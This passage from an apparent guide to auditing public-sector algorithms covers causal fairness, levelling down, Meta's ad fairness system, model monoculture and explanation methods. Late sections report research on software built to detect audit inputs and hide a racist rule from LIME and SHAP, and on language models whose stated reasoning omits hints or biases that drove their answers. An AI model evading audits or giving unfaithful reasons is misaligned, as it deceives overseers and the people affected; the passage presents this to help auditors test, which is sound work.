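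Nobody can see response types. Suppose the office can afford 500 places and gives them to both long-term cells. If the course harms nobody, it would help 100 people in A, 75 of whom get a place, and 75 people in B, 50 of whom get a place. The people it would help have a 75% chance of a place in A and 67% in B, so the rule favours A. But if Mara's cell, A-recent, has the mix with harm from earlier, the course would help 75 people in that cell instead of 25. The chance in A falls to 50%, and the same rule favours B. The office's records are identical in both cases, so the office can't even tell from them which group the rule favours.

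Imai and Jiang make the measure testable with two assumptions, monotonicity and unconfoundedness. Monotonicity means that the decision never affects anyone in the wrong direction. In their example, detention never makes a defendant more likely to commit a crime. In the training example, it would mean that the course never keeps anyone out of a job they would otherwise have had, in which case the share of people helped equals the average effect. Unconfoundedness means that decisions are unrelated to people's potential outcomes once the analyst accounts for what is in the records. A trial that assigns places by lot can ensure unconfoundedness but not monotonicity. An office that assumes monotonicity to prove that its rule is fair has already assumed that the course harms nobody, which lock-in gives it good reason to doubt.

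Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, object that principal fairness assesses decisions using information the decision-makers can't have. In their invented example, surgeons know how ill each cancer patient is. At each level of illness, surgery improves survival equally for men and women, and the surgeons operate on everyone above a certain level. Yet they treat seven eighths of the men whom surgery would save and half of the women it would save, because the men are more often severely ill.

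Plecko and Bareinboim instead propose benefit fairness, which requires people with the same estimated average effect to have the same chance of treatment. An office can test this with trial data, but the requirement is weak, and Plecko and Bareinboim themselves call it minimal. In the training example, only A-recent and B-recent have the same average effect. Both of the office's ranking rules give these cells no places, so both rules pass, although they favour opposite groups. Plecko and Bareinboim add that the benefit itself may reflect discrimination. If the course helps people in B-long-term less because employers reject them, the estimates will carry that discrimination into the office's decisions.

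### Levelling down

Giving the course to both long-term cells satisfies selection parity exactly, since half of each group gets a place. After six months, 55% of A and 40% of B are in work. If a regulator required equal employment in the two groups, the office could comply by withholding the course from A-long-term. Both groups would then be at 40%, which costs 75 people in A their jobs and gains nobody in B anything. This is levelling down. (Whether it also counts as harming those 75 people depends on the baseline.)

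The same allocation is harder to criticise when places are scarce. If the office has only 250 places and gives them all to B-long-term, both groups again end up at 40%, but now B has 50 jobs it would not have had if the places had gone to A. An auditor therefore has to know how many places the office could have offered, as well as how many it did offer. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly distinguishes levelling down that limited resources require from levelling down that comes from the method of enforcing fairness.

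*Resource-constrained Fairness* builds on a critique that Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell published in 2023. They observed that methods for enforcing fairness in machine learning often make some groups worse off to achieve equality. In their view, researchers default to strict equality without gathering evidence to justify this harm. They recommend levelling up, which means setting a minimum acceptable level for every group and improving the system for those below it.

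Philosophers argued about levelling down long before computer scientists did. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, holds that equality matters because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, levelling down improves a situation in one respect, by making it fairer. But equality is only one value among several, so someone who holds this view can still think levelling down is wrong overall.

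The objection rests largely on the idea that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Temkin rejects this. Most people think it is bad in some way for vicious sinners to fare better than saints, even if the saints would gain nothing from the sinners getting what they deserve. I think this is a good defence of caring about equality, but a poor defence of withholding the course. A defender of equality can agree with Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell that a gain in fairness that gets nobody in B a job does not justify the loss of 75 jobs. The two sides are more likely to disagree about cases like selection parity with 250 places, where A loses more jobs than B gains.

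A minimum standard avoids the worst of this. If at least 45% of each group had to be in work, the office would have to send B-recent on the course as well. That would bring B to exactly 45% and leave A at 55%, but it would take 250 more places. If the office can't pay for them, it has to decide again who goes without. A related approach, minimax fairness, minimises the highest error rate of any group. According to *Resource-constrained Fairness*, this approach deals only with harm from inaccurate predictions, whereas levelling up can also address problems such as a low selection rate.

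*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up can mean raising the selection rate or raising the share of true cases that the system catches, so the drafter of such a standard has to choose. It also warns that a rule requiring the same share of each group to be above a minimum can still level down, because lowering that share in every group would satisfy it. For those who want to keep equality as a goal, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining it with a separate floor for each group. With a floor of 55% for A, the office could not close the gap by withholding the course.

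### A fairness system in use

Levelling down also happens in practice. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts bids in the ad auctions so that the people who see an ad resemble the people eligible to see it. The settlement's measure is "variance", half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the ad's views and its share of the eligible audience's views of all ads. If men account for 40% of the ad's views but 50% of the eligible audience's views of all ads, the variance is 10%.

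Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system without access to Meta's data (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to turn the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race. Half the pairs tested for differences by race and half for differences by gender.

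Meta's system reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15. However, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. For the hair product, which Meta's software otherwise showed mostly to Black users and women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad in four of six pairs. When the researchers split the budget between groups instead, the ads reached more people in every group than they did with Meta's system, and cost less. The loss therefore came from how Meta built its system rather than from making delivery fairer.

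The variance figures are weaker evidence than the figures on reach. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's target, so they estimated it by averaging the results of ads with the system on. Those ads were therefore almost bound to look close to the target. The losses in reach and the higher costs don't depend on that estimate, although the two ads in each pair went to different audiences and may have faced different competition.

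Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad under those labels, it did not get the same protection as under the housing label. Black users made up 55–60% of its audience, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% without the system.

### Signs that someone chose the test to suit the result

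Each side in the COMPAS dispute relied on a fairness measure that supported its case. Both measures are reasonable, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but a supplier who reports only one measure when the same data would yield three should have to explain why. It helps if the contract names the measure before anyone has seen the results.

The choice of cutoff deserves the same suspicion. Critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for a high-risk score too low, at 4 out of 10, and suggested 7. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at both cutoffs, which answered the criticism. If a supplier reports results at only one cutoff, readers can't tell whether they would hold at another.

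What the test counts also matters. Meta's settlement counts views, not people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. For one of its targets on race, 19% of ads are allowed to miss the limit. Using data on nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would exclude 78.9% of all views. They showed that the settlement allows this, but did not show that Meta does it.

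Results for whole groups can hide differences within them. An office that gives 125 places to A-long-term and 125 to B-recent has a perfect impact ratio of 1. Among the long-term unemployed, though, half of A gets a place and nobody in B does. But breaking the results down further can also hide discrimination. Imai and Jiang warn that a discriminatory rule can pass a test that compares only people who share some characteristic, if that characteristic closely tracks group membership. If most of B lives in one district, comparing people only within their own district removes most of the comparison between A and B.

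Finally, an independent review may only repeat the supplier's arithmetic. The company that reviews Meta's compliance receives totals from Meta, recalculates the variance and checks it against the targets. Meta proposed the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays for it. The reviewer runs no test ads and gets no information on costs, so it could confirm every figure without noticing that fewer people were seeing the ads.

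## Checking diversity among the people selected and the systems in use

A contract requirement for "diversity" could refer to the people on the course, the systems deciding about the same jobseekers, or the team developing the software. An office can have any one of these kinds of diversity without the others. The EU puts diversity and fairness under one heading, so a drafter may overlook these differences and assume that a fairness test covers everything under it.

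### A varied set of people

*How to be Fair and Diverse?* (2016) defines the diversity of a set as the Shannon entropy of its group shares. If *pᵢ* is the share of the set in category *i*, the formula is:

*diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if everyone is in the same category, 1 if the set splits evenly between two categories, and 2 if it splits evenly among four. The formula covers one characteristic at a time.

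Suppose 12 jobseekers, six from A and six from B, apply for a workshop with four places. The table shows three invented shortlists.

| Shortlist | From A | From B | Previous work | Diversity by group | Diversity by previous work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | All four in warehouses | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Warehouse, shop, office, care home | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Warehouse, shop, office, care home | 1 | 2 |

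Shortlist 1 takes a third of each group, which satisfies selection parity, but everyone on it has the same work experience. Shortlist 2 has the most varied experience possible for four people but includes nobody from group B. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with Nobel laureates. One set of laureates varies widely in age but contains only men, while another has a fair balance of men and women but little variety in age.

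Entropy doesn't suit characteristics like age, because it treats the difference between 34 and 35 the same as the difference between 34 and 60. Max-min diversity, the smallest distance between any two members of the set, works better there. Four people aged 25, 35, 45 and 55 score 10. But a set that scores highly on this measure can still leave out an entire group, according to *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (2026). A drafter who wants both a wide spread and the inclusion of every group therefore needs two requirements. In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Denton and colleagues (2020) offer metrics designed to work alongside fairness constraints.

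An office can't use a formula to decide whether it should want variety. In the training example, giving 125 places to each long-term cell scores 1 by group and 0 by length of unemployment. If the course is meant for the long-term unemployed, the score of 0 is desirable. The requirement should therefore name the characteristic, the reason for wanting variety in it, and the point at which the office measures it. According to *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), making an algorithm select groups equally doesn't guarantee more diversity when other decisions follow. The office should therefore count the people who start the course rather than those the software recommended.

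### When agencies share a model

Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Suppose three agencies each turn away half of their applicants. If they decide independently, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the people who apply to all three are turned away by all three. If they share one model, that figure is 50%. Each agency's own records look the same in both cases, so an audit of any single agency would not reveal the difference.

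The comparison works for benefits or loans, where an agency can accept everyone who qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it fails when the number of places is fixed. If 1,000 people want one place each and three agencies fill 250 places each, 250 people go without, and the agencies' choice of models only affects who those people are. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that sharing a model makes a whole social group more likely to lose out, since that depends on how the available models are biased. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one model than in many.

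Sharing a model can still make decisions worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks candidates with either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. The paper's main theorem is that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators.

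The theorem needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than the second choice. And the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the rival uses the algorithm, and the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator. A firm then does better with its own evaluator, because if it hires second, the algorithm offers only its second choice, while a fresh ranking may offer a different first choice.
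2. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. Somewhere in between is a level of accuracy at which the firm is indifferent.
3. At that level, let the firm use its own evaluator and let the rival switch to one too. The rival now picks less accurately and leaves better candidates behind, so the firm gains. The same is true for the rival, so both do better than if both used the algorithm.
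4. Make the algorithm very slightly more accurate. Both firms now strictly prefer it, and both still end up worse off.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on this damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of rankings would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, as long as the rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The bound covers the worst case and does not estimate the usual loss.

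Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm could pool the information of many. In their simulations, a shared ranking that averaged the separate estimates chose slightly better candidates than separate rankings did, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. They are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

They take more seriously the objection that a single mistake may stop everyone who shares a model from learning. Suppose the first few people from A-long-term to take the course happen to do badly. If every office relies on the same estimates, they may all stop sending such people, and no new results will correct the error. With separate estimates, some offices would probably have better luck and carry on sending them.

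### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

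Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés, letting each firm interview its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. But in the simulations, sharing a model also put people who can't apply widely at less of a disadvantage. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

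*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports the newest measurements. Ten language models chose repeatedly between two invented job candidates, and a candidate counted as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the other. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. If each model's preference were random, the rate would be about 1%.

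Most of that increase may be harmless or even good, because post-trained models give more weight to skills and experience and so agree more about which candidate is better. The age gap is harder to excuse, because the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones even though the researchers varied age independently of qualifications. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and they worked from short profiles instead of full résumés, so the exact rates may not carry over to real hiring.

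In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real screening decisions about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used screening software from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten, which is more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every screening below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

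For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability and competent employers will often agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't tell shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

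A regulator can test for shared rejections by linking agencies' records and comparing how many people every agency rejected with how many would be expected from the agencies' separate rejection rates. If the agencies can't link their records, the regulator can run one sample of files through all their models. Bommasani and colleagues did this with 939 applicants and 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Counting suppliers can't replace these tests, because models from different companies often agree. It is also unclear how far developers can prevent shared rejections. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on training accurate models whose errors don't coincide.

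### Drawing lots

A simpler way to reduce shared rejections is to leave some decisions to chance. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) base their case for this on the work of the philosopher John Broome. Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be shared should have equal chances of getting it, and he finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so a strict cutoff can exclude someone over a meaningless difference in scores.

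They propose a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have a better chance. Suppose the employment office draws lots for its 250 places among the long-term unemployed, and measures the strength of a person's claim by the expected gain from the course. The gain is 30 points in A-long-term and 20 in B-long-term, so the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, 150 places go to A and 100 to B, and 415 people are in work after six months, 10 fewer than if A-long-term got every place.

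One objection to a weighted lottery is that it will sometimes favour a very weak claim over a very strong one. Jain and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Brad Hooker: if one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 1% chance, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a draw. They respond by proposing a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

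The study tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with enough places for a quarter of the people. Half the places went to the people with the highest scores, and a lottery among people near the cutoff decided the rest. Without a lottery, about 63% of places went to people who really were long-term unemployed, and the lottery lowered that share by only 0.8%. That share measures how well the selection predicted long-term unemployment, so the study doesn't show how many fewer people would have found jobs because of the lottery.

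Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness calls for lotteries when claims are unequal. They suggest that perhaps the strongest claim should win, and note that Broome gives no real argument against this. Even if the ideal chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the place to the stronger candidate for certain would be closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against lotteries between people whose claims clearly differ, but it is much weaker near the cutoff, where the office often can't tell whose claim is stronger.

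Jain and colleagues themselves rule out lotteries in criminal courts, because guilt doesn't depend on how a defendant compares with others. Where lotteries are suitable, each agency must hold its own draw, since one shared draw would reject the same people everywhere. A lottery also benefits the employment office by creating a randomised trial among the people in the draw, which the office can use to check its estimates of the average effect.

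### Who builds and tests the software

An office can easily count how many women or former jobseekers worked on its software, but showing that a mixed team finds more faults is much harder. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at one software company for *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, and concluded that diverse teams help to identify bias. Practitioners in the case study in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also described teams whose members have similar backgrounds as a warning sign. These impressions from people who do the work are useful, but neither result is based on a count of the faults that different teams found.

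*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), the best experiment on the causes of bias, had about 400 engineers build algorithms to predict people's performance in maths, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and knowledge of AI ethics. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Each engineer built a separate algorithm, so the experiment provides little evidence about mixed teams, but an office with a limited budget should probably fix its data first.

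The case for consulting users is somewhat better. The case studies in *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describe ordinary users who found harmful behaviour that standard audits struggle to detect. One explanation, given in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), is that some problems only arise, or only look harmful, in particular settings that experts fail to anticipate. But case studies of users who found something can't show how often users miss faults or raise false alarms.

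Who sits on a panel affects its verdicts. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful on average than men did. This difference is a reason to include both, but it doesn't show whose ratings are more accurate.

An office could get better evidence by planting known faults in a copy of its software, then comparing how many the supplier's testers find with how many a panel of caseworkers and jobseekers finds. But even a very good panel couldn't tell whether the course had kept someone like Mara from getting a job.

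### Diversity targets and discrimination law

Diversity and fairness often support each other. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that making a system less discriminatory need not make it less accurate, because there are usually many models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. A supplier that trains and compares several models is more likely to find one that is less discriminatory and about as accurate. Exploration can also help, as in a study of hiring data from a large American company that Hedden and Raghavan cite. In that study, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose estimates were uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that simply took the candidates with the highest estimates.

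The two goals conflict when meeting a target for the mix of people requires treating individuals differently. Suppose nine of the 12 workshop applicants were from A and three were from B. Selection parity would give A three of the four places. Maximizing group diversity would give each group two, which means accepting 22% of A and 67% of B. The impact ratio would be 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold, and this time the people in A would have grounds to complain.

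American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that harms one group more). *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes two principles behind the legal debate. Under the anti-classification principle, any different treatment based on a protected characteristic is discrimination, which rules out reserving places for B. Under the anti-subordination principle, the law should break down group hierarchies even if that means taking group membership into account.

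Replacing group membership with something that closely tracks it may not solve the problem. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023). Fagan (2025) observes in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that an admissions committee could formally ignore race and still pursue its diversity goals through postcodes, schools and parents' income. A lender could use the same kind of data to exclude people while appearing neutral.

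The employment office may be able to avoid the conflict by giving every long-term unemployed person an equal chance in a lottery for the 250 places. Groups A and B would then get 125 places each on average, and the office would never have to look at anyone's group. This works only because the two groups have equal numbers of long-term unemployed people. The office would also need to show that it chose length of unemployment because it reflects who needs the course, not because it produces the right mix.

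## Giving explanations and testing them

An office that ranks people by a score has more to explain than one that draws lots, which can explain a refusal in one sentence. What makes a good explanation depends on who will use it. A jobseeker wants to know whether the office got their case right. A caseworker sees hundreds of recommendations and has to spot the bad ones. An auditor needs to find out what determines the software's decisions across all cases.

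| Audience | What they should be able to do | What helps them | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker | Find mistakes in the file, decide whether to appeal, learn what would change the answer | The facts used and the smallest change that would have reversed the decision | Plant mistakes in sample files and count how many people find them |
| Caseworker | Notice when a recommendation is wrong for this client | The main reasons for the score and a list of what the software doesn't know | Mix in bad recommendations and compare caseworkers who see explanations with caseworkers who don't |
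| Auditor | Find out which characteristics drive decisions, including any the office should not use | The rule itself, or permission to run altered files through the software | Plant a known bias in a copy of the software and check whether the auditor finds it |

If a contract requires only "an explanation of each decision", the supplier can choose the audience that is easiest to satisfy. For example, a chart of 30 contributing factors may be useful to an auditor but not to Mara.

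### A model simple enough to read

The most direct solution is a rule that people can apply on paper. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, counts shallow decision trees and linear models as inherently easier to interpret than deep neural networks. A linear model adds up points. For example, it might give four points for a year or more out of work, two for having no vocational qualification and one for having no driving licence, and offer the course to anyone with at least five. Someone who has been out of work for 14 months and has a licence but no qualification gets six points and a place, which anyone can check by adding four and two.

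Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. One example is a three-line alternative to COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On the Florida data it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

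A readable model's explanation is the rule itself, so the two can't differ. The rule can still be a bad one. The three lines treat young men more harshly than young women, but every reader can see this and object. Simple models work best on tidy records such as ages and dates, and may lose more accuracy on free text. An office can test readability by giving caseworkers the rule and ten files, then counting how often they reach the software's answer.

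### Dividing up a score with Shapley values

If a model is too complicated to read, the office can use feature attribution to estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to the score. One method that Cresswell describes, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the software's behaviour on files similar to the person's and reports the weights. Another uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to software as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

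Suppose the software gives each jobseeker a risk score between 0 and 1, and the average score is 0.2. One jobseeker has been out of work for a long time and has no qualification. Long unemployment alone would raise the score to 0.5, and having no qualification alone would raise it to 0.3, but together they raise it to 0.8. We can divide this increase between the two facts by starting from the average score, adding the facts one at a time, and recording how much each raises the score. We then average each fact's contribution over every possible order.

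| Order | Long unemployment adds | No qualification adds |
|---|---|---|
| Long unemployment first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| No qualification first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The shares add up to 0.6, the gap between this jobseeker's score and the average. The order matters because the two facts reinforce each other. Separately they add 0.3 and 0.1, but together they add 0.6, and the method splits the extra 0.2 equally.

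For *n* facts, the share of fact *i* is:

*φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

Here *S* is any set of the other facts, *|S|* is the number of facts in it, and *v(S)* is the score when the software is given only those facts. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a fact that never changes the score gets nothing, interchangeable facts get equal shares, and a fact's share of the sum of two scores is the sum of its shares of each. With 20 facts there are more than a million sets, so programs often estimate the values from a sample.

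People can easily misread the result as advice. The share for having no qualification is 0.2, but getting one would lower the jobseeker's score by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. The shares also explain only the forecast, so a caseworker who sees that long unemployment added 0.4 knows why the predicted risk is high, but not whether the course would lower the jobseeker's risk.

### What would have changed the answer

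A counterfactual explanation describes a change to someone's file that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It starts with the answer the person wanted, searches for altered versions of the file that would produce it, and reports the one closest to the real file. In symbols, the search looks for the altered file *x′* that minimises:

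*λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term measures how far the software's score for the altered file, *f(x′)*, is from the target score, *y′*. The second measures the distance between the altered file and the real one, *x*. Raising *λ* gives more weight to reaching the target score relative to staying close to the real file.

Somebody has to decide what counts as close. Getting a driving licence might be a smaller or larger change than moving to another district, and that decision determines which explanation the person receives. The same refusal often has several valid explanations, so a supplier could pick the least embarrassing one.

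An invented jobseeker has been out of work for eight months, and the office refuses him a place because its rule requires twelve. His letter reads, "If you had been out of work for twelve months, you would have been offered a place." This is true, and it would be useful if the office had the wrong date on file. But it gives him no useful advice, since he can meet the condition only by staying out of work for four more months. In the training example, 50% of people in A-long-term are in work with the course, while 60% of people in A-recent are in work without it. These are different people, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of waiting, but nobody should recommend waiting.

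The letter also doesn't show whether the course would have helped him. A supplier can rerun the software to find out how it would have treated a different file, but that doesn't show how a different decision would have changed his life.

A contract can require suppliers to suggest only changes that people can make. There are none for this jobseeker, so his letter should state the rule, tell him how to correct a wrong date and give the day he becomes eligible.

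### How attributions mislead

Two programs can give a person the same Shapley values and still respond differently when the person's circumstances change, so the values alone can't predict the response. A second program might also score the unqualified long-term jobseeker at 0.8, with the same average of 0.2, but give 0.6 for long unemployment alone and 0.4 for having no qualification alone. The shares are again 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the course goes to everyone who scores above 0.55, and the jobseeker then gets a qualification. The score falls to 0.5 under the first program, so the jobseeker loses the place, but only to 0.6 under the second, so the jobseeker keeps it.

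Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the total and whose shares for a sum of models equal the sums of the shares for each model. For model types as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether raising a particular input would raise the score. The theorem doesn't imply that they always do that badly, but an office with a concrete question can usually answer it more reliably by running altered files through the software, as the researchers also recommend.

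Attribution methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. To calculate a score from only some of the facts, a program has to fill in the others, and it can do this in more than one way. Suppose the software uses only length of unemployment, and gives 0.8 to the long-term unemployed and 0.2 to everyone else. Half of the jobseekers are long-term unemployed, so the average score is 0.5. Suppose also that everyone in that half is over 50 and nobody else is.

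A report labelled only "SHAP values" could contain either of two results, depending on how the program fills in missing facts. If it draws them from the whole population, a long-term jobseeker's length of unemployment gets a share of 0.3 and age gets 0. If it draws them from people who share the known facts, each gets 0.15, because knowing someone's age is as good as knowing how long they have been out of work. An auditor who wants to know whether the software uses people's ages needs the first version. The second shows that age goes along with high scores, which may matter for indirect discrimination.

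In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six popular explanation methods and found that the methods often gave different answers about which facts mattered most. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way to choose between methods and tended to use rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar one. A supplier could therefore try several methods and show the office the explanation that looks best, so the contract should name the method and its settings in advance.

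Software can be designed so that explanations of its decisions hide its bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how. LIME and SHAP explain decisions by running many altered files through the software, and these files often combine facts in ways that no real person's file would. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such files. Their program then applied a racist rule to real people and a harmless rule to the artificial files, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule. The researchers built this program themselves and did not find it in a commercial product. Even so, an auditor who suspects a supplier should test with realistic files and change one fact at a time.

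Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Cresswell cites Dai and colleagues, who found this quite common in after-the-fact explanations of neural networks. An office that checks only the average accuracy of its explanations could miss that they are misleading for group B.

An easy way to test an explanation method is to scramble the model and see whether the explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced what image-recognition models had learned with random numbers. Some explanation methods still produced almost the same picture, so that picture could not have depended much on what the model had learned. An office can ask its supplier to run the same test on a copy of the software the office uses.

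### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write explanations that are much easier to read than a list of shares. An office could have a model review a jobseeker's file, recommend a decision and write a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph may be polite, relevant and consistent with the file, yet not reflect what led to the recommendation.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons by adding information that should not affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, an honest explanation would mention that information. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25%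 of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

Without planted hints, the problem looks smaller. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then whether the second came out before the first. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably inventing the arguments to fit. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model does badly on the hint test, but the two results are compatible. The hint experiment counts only cases in which something improper has already influenced the answer, whereas the reversed questions detect one kind of contradiction in ordinary use.

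Hiring is closer to the office's situation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which candidates to interview. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between candidates of different race or gender. The models favoured Black and female candidates, but their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

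These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the same test works on them. An office can change only the name or the college in a few hundred real files and compare the recommendations. If the recommendations differ, the model is using the name or the college, even if its stated reasons sound respectable. Finding no difference is still better evidence about bias than the stated reasons are.

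### Whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate explanation may still not help the caseworker. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. They randomly varied whether participants could see how the model worked and whether it used two facts about each flat or eight. Participants who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Being able to see how a model worked also made participants worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

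Explanations can also make people trust AI too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. People working with AI did better than people or AI alone, but explanations did not improve results further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

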